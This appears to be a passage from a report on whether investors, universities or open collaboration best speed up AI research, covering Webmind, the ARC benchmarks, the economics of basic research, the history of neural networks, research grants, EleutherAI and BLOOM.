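In 1998 the founders assumed that the products would run on the AI. They soon found that simpler software could predict markets and sort documents without it. This made the products easier to finish, but much of the work on them did little for the core AI. The products did not pay for the research either. Potential buyers distrusted anyone who said they could predict markets, and many of the internet companies interested in the document software ran out of money when the technology boom ended.

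In the summer of 2000, Webmind agreed to a deal with an overseas media company, which was to invest and help sell the software. After eight months of negotiation, the investor pulled out while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer, according to Webmind's notice of its likely bankruptcy. Goertzel then lined up money from associates of the chief executive, but much of it fell through after a minor scandal involving one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

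### Investors, management or the design?

A week later Goertzel blamed the failure partly on bad luck, but he also listed many mistakes of his own. Webmind had no good process for turning its research into products. It hired too many scientists and too few people who could sell, and for a long time it gave customers weeks of free expert help. It also didn't pursue other investors eagerly enough while it waited for the media company. By the end, its large debts put off anyone who might have rescued it.

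Goertzel argued that creative research is inherently inefficient, because researchers have to follow some paths that turn out to be dead ends. He therefore did not think better management could have produced a thinking machine on time. In retrospect, he wished for about five years of guaranteed funding, like that of companies that design new computer chips. He thought he could have raised it in 1998 if he had known more about business, so even he did not see investors' impatience as something that could not be changed.

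The design also had serious problems. The team completed version 0.5 of the AI, with over 750,000 lines of code, at the start of 2001. It was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and nobody had yet managed to tune its hundreds of interacting settings. The team had also tried to make it learn language by finding patterns in text, but this worked badly, so they turned to rules written by linguists. OpenAI later had great success with learning from text, using a different method and vastly more data and compute.

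Goertzel still expected a program capable of intelligent conversation within one to three years, but his earlier forecasts had already failed. Five years of funding from 1998 would have kept Webmind going until 2003, but it probably would not have produced general intelligence by then. Goertzel went on to develop related ideas in OpenCog, an open-source project, which has not produced general intelligence either. His essay also mentions Cyc, a Texas project that had been running since 1984 and, in his view, had little to show for it.

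Webmind is weak evidence that investors slow AI development. It closed when it did because its investors withdrew, but management had left it unable to survive one cancelled deal, and the design of its AI is the most likely reason it had no thinking machine to sell. The need for early revenue did draw effort away from the core AI, which most of the staff were not working on at the end. But it is hard to think of another funder who would have paid for 130 people to pursue Goertzel's theory of mind.

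### Chollet's claim on his own tests

Unlike most critics of language models, Chollet designed a test of what he thought they lacked. Each puzzle in ARC, which he published in 2019, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need very little knowledge, and each has a different rule, so memory should help little. Average people scored about 85%, according to Chollet, while the best AI system in June 2024 scored about 35%.

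He told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. He agreed that if one did so without training designed to anticipate the test, the field would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI. That December he announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained the model partly on ARC's public practice puzzles, so it did not quite meet his condition.

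Harder versions of the test followed. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with small interactive worlds where the player must discover the rules and goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

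These scores are strong evidence against the view that language models are a dead end. Chollet built the tests to measure how well a system adapts to new problems, and companies that began with language models have now passed or nearly passed each version. The gap between 100% and 70.3% shows that the software around a model still matters a lot, but even the lower score would have seemed remarkable in March.

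Chollet was partly right, because the models that passed differ in more than size from the ones he criticised in 2024. Their developers used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering, which is closer to the deliberate problem-solving he said was missing. In the 2024 interview, Patel said he had friends who expected laboratories to add this kind of training to language models within a couple of years. Chollet replied that the architecture for reasoning was the hard part. Patel's friends were right, and investors' money had paid for both the language models and the reasoning added to them.

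The scores do not show that other approaches would have been slower. Nobody spent hundreds of billions of dollars on program search or world models, so we have no result to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's. Another approach might have reached the same scores sooner, or just as soon for much less money. The tests also do not measure how much faster research would have gone if OpenAI and Google had kept publishing their methods.

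A delay of five to ten years is now hard to believe, however. If AGI arrived in 2030, a delay that long would mean it could have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI. A delay of a year or two is much easier to defend, and so is the complaint that the present approach wastes money. Sutton's company aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. If that system matched today's frontier models on a small budget, the critics would have their first direct evidence that investors had backed the slower approach.

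## The case for universities first and companies later

Economists have long argued that companies spend too little on research that is far from becoming a product, even when the benefits to society would justify the cost. They usually conclude that governments and charities should pay for the early work, mostly in universities, and that companies should take over when a product is close. A newer version of the argument is based on scientists' freedom and gives a rule for when companies should take over. Neither version includes the cost of compute, which makes a large difference for AI.

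### Why companies underfund basic research

The economist Richard Nelson made the argument in 1959, after working at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. One of his examples was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera, from which they fell ill and recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them, they stayed healthy, and he changed his research to find out why. A company that had hired Pasteur to study sick chickens could not have planned for this result, and other people would have gained most of its value. Nelson thought that companies with many products were the most likely to pay for basic research, because they had the best chance of using the results.

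Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they have no reason to pay. Anyone who buys it can pass it on for almost nothing. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagined tests showing that a certain metal resists heat. Under a perfect patent system, everyone who used the metal for that reason would pay the discoverer, and so would the next inventor who tested similar metals because of the first result. No real patent law can achieve this, so the discoverer collects only part of what the discovery is worth.

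Research is also risky, and insuring a company against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution. He expected companies to neglect basic research most of all, because its results are useful only for further research. He also thought early work on a problem should include a wide variety of studies, since nobody yet knows which is best. Funders should then drop the less promising ones as results come in, he thought. Funders need to see everyone's results to do this well, and competing companies have good reasons to hide theirs.

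Arrow was less hopeful than Nelson about dominant companies. Suppose a monopolist earns $10 billion a year from an old product and would earn $12 billion from a better one. It would gain only $2 billion a year by inventing the better product, while an independent inventor who could license it to a competitive industry might collect the full $12 billion. Google was in a similar position before ChatGPT because it had a search business to protect.

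The $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single private round seems inconsistent with the prediction that companies will invest too little. AI companies have partly escaped Arrow's problem by selling a model's answers and keeping its design secret, so customers can try the product without learning how to make it. Staff who change jobs still take some methods with them, as Arrow expected, but a company can keep a lead long enough to earn a great deal from it. His argument is more convincing for results that nobody can hide inside a product, such as a new theory of how learning works or a dataset that is useful because everyone tests on it.

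Even where the argument holds, it is a reason to subsidise basic research, but not necessarily to do it in universities. A government could pay companies to do the same work. Nelson originally answered that universities are more used to publishing everything they find. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) thought that he and Arrow had relied too much on market failure. He now believed that economists had to study how scientific communities work and what universities are good at to explain why universities do basic research.

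### Creative control against focus

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, found that universities should often do the early work, even if a company can own an idea completely at any stage, an assumption that removes much of Arrow's problem. They suggested that universities are good at giving scientists creative control. Companies have focus, because a manager can put everyone on the most valuable task, for example by buying equipment that is no use for anything else.

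In the model, an idea must pass through a fixed number of stages to become a product, and it is worth nothing if any stage fails. The letters below are unrelated to those in Kortum and Lerner's formula:

- V is the value of the finished product.
- p is the chance that a scientist who works on the practical next step completes the stage.
- α is the chance that scientists would choose that step themselves once they have studied the problem. Otherwise they prefer other work, which does nothing for the product.
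- z is the cost to a scientist, in money, of having to do the work he or she likes less.
- R is the pay that the scientist could get in another profession.

A university has to pay only R, because its scientists always do what they prefer. A company always assigns the practical step. Scientists cannot tell in advance whether they will like it, but they know there is a chance of 1 − α that they won't, so they ask for (1 − α)z in extra pay. The university wage wₐ and the company wage wₚ are therefore:

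wₐ = R

wₚ = R + (1 − α)z

Scott Stern's 2004 study of new biology PhDs supports the idea that scientists accept lower pay for freedom. He compared the job offers each person received, so differences in ability could not explain the results. Jobs that allowed scientists to pursue their own research, or encouraged them to publish, paid less. Aghion and colleagues put the gap at roughly 20–30% of salary.

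Now suppose that only one stage remains and the employer hires one scientist. The expected gain is pV − wₚ in a company and αpV − wₐ in a university. The company does better when:

pV − wₚ > αpV − wₐ

(1 − α)pV > (1 − α)z

pV > z

A manager's orders matter only when the scientist would have done something else. The orders then add pV to the expected value of the work and make the scientist worse off by z, so they are worth giving only if pV is greater than z.

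The same rule applies at earlier stages, with V replaced by X, the value of an idea that has just passed the stage in question. X is small at first, because the idea could still fail at any of the many remaining stages and each one costs wages, but it grows with each success. If pX is below z at the start, the work should therefore begin in universities and move to companies once pX rises above z. Aghion and colleagues prove that it should never move back, even if a later stage is much harder than the ones before it. A hard later stage lowers the value of reaching it, so companies have less reason to own the earlier work too.

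In an invented example, R is $100,000, z is $250,000, α is 90% and p is 10%. A company then pays $125,000, or 25% more than a university.

| Value of passing the stage (X) | pX | Company's expected gain | University's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $875,000 | $800,000 |
| $2 million | $200,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| $1.2 million | $120,000 | −$5,000 | $8,000 |

In the last row, no company would take up the idea, but it is still worth studying in a university. The university's advantage is small, at most $13,000 per scientist. Aghion and colleagues concede that a wage gap of 20–30% is not enormous, but they think it understates the benefit of freedom. Stern could study only people who were considering both kinds of job, which leaves out scientists who would not join a company for any likely wage. Companies also have to pay managers to direct the work.

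Companies enter earlier when the prize is bigger. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a ten-stage drug worth $10 billion. If an idea that has passed the first stage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the other nine, it is worth about $10 million, and saving $100,000 a year on each scientist matters. If the prize were AGI, and AGI were worth $1 trillion to its owner, an idea at the same stage with the same odds would be worth about $1 billion, and the saving would hardly matter. This may be one reason why investors now pay for AI research that is years away from a product. Before 2012, few people would have valued neural networks nearly that highly.

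### What happens when companies take over too early

University administrators may sell an idea too early. This became a common worry after 1980, when the Bayh–Dole Act gave American universities the right to patent discoveries made with government money. The number of patents granted to university scientists rose from about 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998. Nelson complained that some holders of patents on basic science had used them to keep out competing researchers.

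Aghion and colleagues work through an example with eight stages, in which V is 100, p is 0.1, α is 0.5, z is 1 and R is zero. University scientists therefore cost nothing, while company scientists cost 0.5 each. Each scientist who works on the practical step has a separate 10% chance of completing the stage. A university can put any number of scientists on a stage, so the stage succeeds whenever they prefer the practical step, which is half the time. A company with n scientists has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of completing a stage, and it stops hiring when another scientist would cost more than he or she adds.

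The first and last columns below show the two handovers that Aghion and colleagues compare. The middle column shows the results of their equations for an intermediate handover.

| | Company takes over after stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing stage 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of passing stage 2 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of passing stage 3 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
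| Chance of passing stages 4 to 8 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a finished product | 4.4% | 11.2% | 7.8% |
| Expected gain after wages | 0.06 | 1.48 | 2.08 |

With early privatisation, a company buys the idea after stage 1, as soon as any company is willing to pay for it. The idea is still worth so little that the company hires only 2.1 scientists (the model allows fractions) and has a 20% chance of passing stage 2. The chance of a finished product is 4.4%, compared with 7.8% under the best handover, which comes after stage 3.

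"Best" here means the largest expected gain after wages. Someone who cared only about getting the product would choose the middle column, because by stage 3 a company would hire about 12 scientists and have a better chance of success than a university. The model doesn't include time, but we can roughly estimate speed by assuming that researchers start from the beginning after each failure. On average they would need about 23 attempts with early privatisation, 13 with the best handover and nine with a handover after stage 2. The fastest arrangement therefore still begins in universities, but it brings companies in sooner than the best one does.

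These figures overstate the advantage of universities because they are based on a free and unlimited supply of university scientists. A real grant budget would limit how many people could work on stage 2, which would narrow the gap between 20% and 50%.

### Side lines and broken promises

In the basic model, whatever scientists do out of private interest is worthless. Aghion and colleagues then drop this assumption and let such work occasionally start a new line of research. A company should now take over only when:

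pX > z + S

S is the expected value of the new lines of research that university scientists would start but company scientists would not. It depends on the chance of a new idea, the number of lines of research it opens and the value of each. The larger S is, the longer the work should stay in universities.

Suppose a company owns an idea with two uses, one two stages from a product and the other five. The second use may be more valuable at university wages but lose money at company wages. The company will then put all its scientists on the first use, and nobody else can work on the second because the company owns the idea. Chollet and LeCun make a similar argument about language models, except that no AI company owns the rival ideas, so academics can work on program search or world models if they can pay for the experiments.

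Aghion and colleagues cite research by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg on 49 venture-backed firms, most of them in biotechnology or computing. Only one changed its main line of business between its first business plan and the third year after it went public. But the sample includes only firms that went public, so it leaves out any that changed direction and then failed or were sold. OpenAI did change direction, but it also closed its robotics team, as the model predicts a company will do with a side line.

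Some companies try to offer academic freedom. Google and 3M, for example, have let certain employees spend one day a week on their own research. Aghion and colleagues argue that a company cannot fully commit to this, because managers leave scientists alone when learning enough to direct them isn't worth the effort, and that effort becomes more worthwhile as a product gets closer. LeCun's 12 years at Meta fit this account fairly well. University administrators gain much less from directing research, and tenure makes it hard for them to do so.

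The model's strict order, with universities always first, is its least realistic feature. Nelson studied the history of the transistor, in which William Shockley's team at Bell Labs built an amplifier that worked for reasons they had not predicted. Shockley then revised the theory, and his work won a Nobel Prize. Similarly, AI companies build models that nobody fully understands, and scientists try to explain them afterwards. Universities can do much of this later research too, but only if they have access to the models.

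### When experiments are expensive

Wages are the only cost in Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's model. That was reasonable for an AI scientist with a desktop computer, but it leaves out compute, the main expense of a frontier laboratory. The extension below, which is original to this report, adds a compute cost of c for each scientist, the same in both sectors.

An idea is worth pursuing in a company if pX − R − (1 − α)z − c is above zero, and in a university if αpX − R − c is above zero. The lowest values of pX at which each can break even are therefore:

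company: pX = R + c + (1 − α)z

university: pX = (R + c)/α

Universities can start earlier than companies if their break-even value is lower:

(R + c)/α < R + c + (1 − α)z

Multiplying both sides by α and collecting the terms in R + c gives:

(1 − α)(R + c) < α(1 − α)z

R + c < αz

Without compute, the condition was that αz exceeds R. With compute at cost c, αz has to exceed R + c. When university scientists follow another interest, the employer loses only their salaries if they work with pencil and paper, but also loses the cost of the machines if they are running large experiments. If c is high enough, this waste outweighs the saving on wages, and a university is no longer the better choice at any stage.

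With the earlier figures, αz is $225,000 and R is $100,000, so universities keep a role as long as compute costs less than $125,000 per scientist. Outside estimates put the cost of GPT-3's final training run at $5 million to $12 million, so if a stage lasts a year, 40 to 96 scientists would have to share the run to stay within that limit. GPT-4's training cost more than $100 million and would need at least 800. These thresholds depend heavily on α and z, which nobody has measured for AI researchers. But the cost of the largest experiments has risen so much faster than salaries that reasonable changes to α and z would not justify training frontier models in universities.

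Universities would still have the advantage in research that needs little compute, such as theory or new methods that researchers can test on small models. Companies could then test the promising methods at large scale. But some methods work only at large scale, so small tests would wrongly reject them.

Funders can also reduce the waste by paying for compute only when scientists choose the practical step. A university's expected gain is then α(pX − c) − R, and the condition for starting earlier than a company is again αz > R, however large c is. Public computing centres that award machine time to particular proposals work a little like this. But a committee then has to judge which proposals are practical, and scientists lose some of the freedom they accepted lower pay to get.

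### Who paid for neural networks

Neural networks, the basis of deep learning, were unfashionable for much of their history, so they are a good test of who funds research far from a product. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Geoffrey Hinton struggled to find an academic home for this work in the 1970s. Between 1976 and 1986 he worked at three universities and a branch of Britain's Medical Research Council. In 1986 he and two former colleagues published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a method that works backwards through a network to calculate how each connection should change to reduce errors.

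Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 and became a fellow of CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is funded by governments and private donors. In 2004, when most AI researchers had given up on neural networks, CIFAR started a programme on them, led by Hinton. Its members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The programme was small and paid largely for researchers to meet and work together, which mattered more than usual because the field had few supporters.

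American public money helped too. The National Science Foundation's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* says the agency funded researchers whose neural networks recognised handwritten numbers in the 1980s. The agency also supported Andrew Barto, who developed reinforcement learning with Sutton, and Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. It has an interest in claiming credit for successful work, and it does not say how much it gave.

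Companies also did some of the most important work. LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and developed networks that could read handwriting. By the mid-1990s banks were using them, and at one point they read more than 10% of cheques deposited in the United States. But they did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to other work.

Nvidia, a listed company that made graphics chips for gamers, announced software in 2006 that let scientists use the chips for other calculations. Investors disliked the expense, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, continued anyway. He was not thinking of neural networks in particular, but the chips turned out to be very good for training them.

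Li began ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She planned to hire students to label the pictures, until she and a graduate student calculated that it would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to about two years. Her laboratory nearly ran out of money, but the finished collection had 14 million images, each checked by three people. When she presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference assigned her a poster instead of a lecture.

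Three years later, Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, entered a neural network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet competition. They trained it on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 85% of the pictures, 10 percentage points better than the previous year's winner. Its design was close to that of LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but it had 60 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as the one he described in 1998.

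Hinton and his students then formed a company with no product, so that a large firm could buy it and hire them. Google paid $44 million for it within months. Google mainly gained three researchers and what they knew, since other groups could read about AlexNet and copy it.

### How well the model fits

The history of neural networks fits the model in several ways. Scientists with creative control kept working on them when companies saw little money in them. Their compute was cheap, so c was close to zero. A company with focus and far more machines took over once the value of the work was clear.

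The history of neural networks also shows that academic freedom can work better than the model suggests. Aghion and colleagues assume that all scientists at a given stage have the same preferences. In 2008 most computer scientists preferred other methods to neural networks. If all of them had, research on neural networks would have stopped. It continued because a few disagreed and their universities could not order them to change. A few such people can keep a line of research going when experiments are cheap.

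The model fits the order of events less well. Neural networks went from universities to Bell Labs, back to universities for most of the 2000s, and then to Google. Defenders of the model can call the second university period a new sideline that companies had neglected, but they could explain away almost any reversal in this way. Bell Labs, Nvidia and Amazon each supplied something that the universities used, and two of those companies had made it for customers who had nothing to do with neural networks. After 2012 companies did much of the early-stage research themselves, including the invention of the transformer at Google.

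Investors probably would not have been faster in the 1990s. According to Understanding AI, LeCun could not have trained a network as large as AlexNet then, because no chip was powerful enough and the labelled images did not exist. After 2006, when GPUs became easier to use for science, a rich backer might have saved a few years at most. Li could have hired more people to label pictures, and somebody might have tried a large neural network on ImageNet before 2012. But the backer would have had to pick Hinton and Li when most of their colleagues thought they were wrong.

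### Patient and impatient grants

University scientists are less free than the model assumes, because they need grants. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, of the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two but advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. When he applied for more money in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

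*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) asks whether scientists would make more discoveries like this if their funding came on better terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds people instead of projects. It appoints scientists for five years at a time, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction when an idea fails. The first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointments get two more years of funding while they look for other support. An ordinary NIH grant pays for a specific project, runs for about three to five years and is harder to renew after a failure.

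Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI group, and tracked how each group's work changed over time. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that had less impact than anything they had written before. Their topics became more novel, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The increase in both highly cited and low-impact papers suggests that HHMI scientists took bigger risks.

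The 96% figure probably overstates the effect of freedom alone. The blog Nintil points out that HHMI looks for people who have already had a big success. Before their appointments, its scientists had on average 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the comparison group. By the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, only 16% higher. This comparison lacks the study's statistical adjustments, so it does not refute the result, but it shows how much of the gap existed from the start. HHMI scientists also get more money and prestige, and the prestige may lead other researchers to cite them more. Azoulay and colleagues recognise these problems but could only partly deal with them.

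Nintil also doubts that the difference between the two funders is as sharp as the study implies. Fewer than 10% of the NIH's standard grants run for three years or less, and many HHMI scientists hold NIH grants too. The scheme might not work as well for thousands of ordinary scientists as it does for a few hundred exceptional ones.

A funder could instead follow Arrow's advice to start many projects and drop the weak ones early. Nintil cites a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which this is the best way to find breakthroughs. Venture capitalists do something similar when they release money in stages. Nintil objects that scientists choose what to propose according to how long they expect to be funded. If they know that a funder will stop early, they will not propose anything that takes ten years to look successful, so the funder will not receive proposals for the projects it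 most wants.

HHMI and the NIH both pay mainly for research at universities and similar institutions, so the study is better evidence about the terms of funding than about universities. Investors can offer patient terms too. Azoulay and colleagues cite Tian and Wang, who found that start-ups were more innovative when their venture capitalists tolerated failure, and Lerner and Wulf, who found that companies whose research heads had more long-term pay produced more heavily cited patents. Goertzel wished he had raised five years of guaranteed money for Webmind, which is as long as one HHMI appointment.

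## The case for open collaboration

Universities help research move faster partly because they publish results for others to build on. Defenders of open collaboration would also share unfinished work. People who can see each other's code don't have to write the same thing twice, and a project that anyone can join may attract more talent than any employer could hire. Everyone can also start from the latest improvement as soon as someone makes it. Volunteers have built excellent software this way, but they have found large AI models much harder to build, mainly because training one takes more compute than volunteers own.

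### How volunteers build software

In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, started Linux, an operating system (the software that manages a computer and runs its other programs). He accepted contributions over the internet from almost anyone and sometimes released a new version more than once a day. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997), an experienced programmer, described his shock that this worked. He had thought that such complex software had to be built like a cathedral, by a few experts who worked in isolation and released nothing until it was ready. Torvalds's project reminded him more of a noisy bazaar.

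*Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of the same essay, attributes the speed of Linux's development to the way its users found and fixed faults. It sums up the idea as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Each user tries the program in a slightly different way, so a large group soon finds most of the faults, and someone will know how to fix each one. Torvalds thought finding a fault was harder than fixing it. Frequent releases also save effort, because people stop looking for a fault once they receive a version without it.

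Large groups usually lose a lot of time to communication. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, observed in the 1970s that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If everyone has to talk to everyone else, the number of pairs in a group of N people is:

N(N − 1)/2

A thousand people form 499,500 possible pairs, but most contributors to an open-source project work on separate pieces and deal only with a small core of maintainers. If there are three maintainers who all talk to each other, and each of the other 997 people deals with one of them, only 1,000 pairs need to talk.

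This works only if the project can be split into pieces. Raymond also thought that nobody could start a project in the bazaar style, because volunteers need a running program to test and improve. And a bazaar does not always prevent waste. Poul-Henning Kamp, a programmer, complained in Communications of the ACM that building the Firefox web browser on his system required 122 other software packages, many of them overlapping. One handled TIFF images, which the finished browser could not display.

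### Why programmers work for nothing

Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why skilled programmers would give their work away. They studied three projects, including Apache, the software that many websites use to send pages to visitors. Apache began when Brian Behlendorf, who ran *Wired* magazine's website, and six other developers grew frustrated with the University of Illinois group that maintained the software they used. They pooled their own fixes instead. Apache's share of publicly visible web servers rose from 31% in April 1996 to 55% in September 1999.

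Behlendorf and his colleagues needed the software for their own jobs, so they benefited from it immediately. Lerner and Tirole argue that programmers also contribute to build their reputations. Anyone can read open code and see who solved a hard problem, whereas a company's customers cannot tell which employee wrote which part of a closed program. A good reputation can lead to a job or investment. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had shown their talent in open source before they raised venture capital. Hann and colleagues later found that Apache contributors who rose through the project's ranks earned 13% to 27% more, depending on the rank.

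If this is right, volunteers will prefer difficult problems that other programmers notice. They will tend to neglect instruction manuals and easy-to-use interfaces, as Lerner and Tirole observed. Companies can pay people to do this dull work because they earn money from code they keep closed. Even in 2000, many of Apache's new contributors worked on it as part of their jobs at companies, so investors were already paying for some open collaboration.

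### Two plans for open-source AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, hoped to build a machine more intelligent than people by similar means. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005, because he feared nanotechnology weapons might otherwise come first. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, so he planned for volunteers to write and test a shared core. He expected each brilliant idea to attract more volunteers.

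Yudkowsky's plan relied on businesses and a nonprofit as well as volunteers. The first versions of the software would make ordinary programming cheaper, giving businesses a reason to adopt and improve it. He expected much of the project's speed to come from the resulting industry, as it had with the World Wide Web. A nonprofit would pay for the first prototype and for the final project, an AI able to redesign itself.

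The nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, opened in July 2000 but dropped the open-source plan. In a note added to the document, Yudkowsky explained that a private team might need fewer resources than he had thought, and that he was keeping the original plan as a fallback. He had published little more than ideas for the shared core, so dropping the plan is not evidence that open source failed.

After Webmind closed, Goertzel developed a new design through a small company, Novamente, and released part of the code through OpenCog, an open-source project he started in 2008. Two years later he estimated that about 40% of the design existed as working code. Novamente's commercial projects had largely determined which parts were built, much as Webmind's products had drawn effort away from its core AI.

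Goertzel wanted 33 full-time staff, at a cost of about $5 million a year for five years, to build a system with the abilities of a small child, but he had money for only a handful. He also thought that at least half the staff should have already worked on his systems, because newcomers would take too long to learn them. This is a serious difficulty for open collaboration, because a volunteer can fix one fault in Linux after an evening of reading but may need months to contribute to an unfinished theory of how the mind works. The design may also have been wrong, in which case more volunteers would not have helped.

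### Why a training run is hard to share

The work of building today's large models is difficult to share for a different reason. Programmers can write and test parts of Linux separately, but all the parts of a neural network change together during training. At each step, the machines work out changes to the parameters from different pieces of text, then combine those changes to update the model. They need the updated parameters to begin the next step.

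Suppose volunteers tried to train a model with 176 billion parameters on their home computers. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 352 gigabytes, enough to fill 15 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. One full set of changes to the parameters would be the same size, and a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need nearly eight hours to send it. Sending 50,000 sets would take about 45 years. Machines in a data centre exchange the same information over links thousands of times faster.

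Engineers can reduce the data traffic between sites by letting each site train alone for a while before it shares its changes. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. But the model was only about a seventeenth the size of GPT-3, and somebody still had to pay for the expensive data-centre computers it was trained on.

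Maintainers of an AI model also have difficulty telling whether a contribution helps. A Linux maintainer can often test a proposed change in minutes. If someone suggests a different mix of training text, a model's maintainers may need another full training run to find out whether it is better, because tests on small models can mislead. Contributors who disagree with the maintainers also cannot make their own version of the model cheaply, as they could with Linux.

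The work before and after the main training run is much easier to divide. People can collect text, write training software, design tests or adapt a finished model to a new language without constant coordination. Open collaboration on AI has been most successful at these tasks.

### EleutherAI and the $100 million offer

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. OpenAI had described GPT-3 two months earlier but had not released it, and the volunteers wanted to build a version that anyone could study. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server, read the discussions and offer to help. Some people with no research experience were leading projects within weeks.

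EleutherAI released models with 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6 billion and finally 20 billion parameters. The last, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 and was then the largest English language model that the public could download. It was still only about a ninth of the size of GPT-3, which had come out 21 months earlier. The group depended on companies for compute, including Google, which lends chips to researchers through one of its programmes, and the cloud provider CoreWeave.

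EleutherAI also made the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training models, and a set of programs for testing them. Many other groups adopted both, which saved them from repeating the same work. The text collection and the programs may therefore have sped up research more than EleutherAI's models did.

Phang and colleagues compare their method with the development of Linux, and say the method turned discussions into experiments quickly. They also admit its drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or never finished it. Other researchers could take an idea from the public discussions and publish it first without giving credit, and a rich laboratory could test it sooner than EleutherAI. This loss of credit is a problem for Lerner and Tirole's explanation of why people contribute, because volunteers who do not get credit gain little reputation.

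EleutherAI became a formal nonprofit in early 2023. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), a prominent venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for the group if it gave up its charitable status, but its head, Stella Biderman, declined. Its annual budget was under $3 million and came from foundations and AI companies. Employees who left for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tripled or quadrupled their pay.

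Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that EleutherAI no longer tried to build the largest open models because others with far bigger budgets were doing so. It now concentrates on how models make decisions, and on data and software that other researchers use. With $100 million from investors, it could have kept building such models for longer, but perhaps not by much, since OpenAI spent more than that on training GPT-4 alone. EleutherAI would also have owed the investors a return, and might have had to stop giving its work away.

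### BLOOM, a model paid for by taxpayers

BLOOM is probably the best example of a large model built by open collaboration. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) reported in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for the project, BigScience, and that hundreds of them contributed directly. Participants split into 30 working groups on subjects such as data, model design, testing and law. They collected text from 498 datasets in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

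BLOOM's training run was much more centralised. A small group of engineers ran it for about three and a half months on 384 GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. French public bodies provided the compute, which BigScience valued at about €3 million, and the project started only after winning this grant. Hugging Face, a venture-backed company that hosts AI models, organised much of the work with French researchers, so BLOOM drew on volunteers, public money and private investment.

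BLOOM came out in July 2022, 26 months after OpenAI described GPT-3. It has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and performed roughly as well as the original GPT-3 in English, but companies had better models by then. BLOOM was therefore slow as measured by when a capability first appears, but it did much better on how soon others could build on the work. Researchers could download BLOOM and study how its makers had built it, while they could only rent access to GPT-3 from OpenAI.

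BigScience also set out to train a model on many languages, a goal that companies had mostly neglected. Le Scao and colleagues point out that most large models at the time were trained mainly on English text. Training on many languages probably made BLOOM weaker in English than an English-only model of the same size, so its English scores understate what the volunteers achieved.

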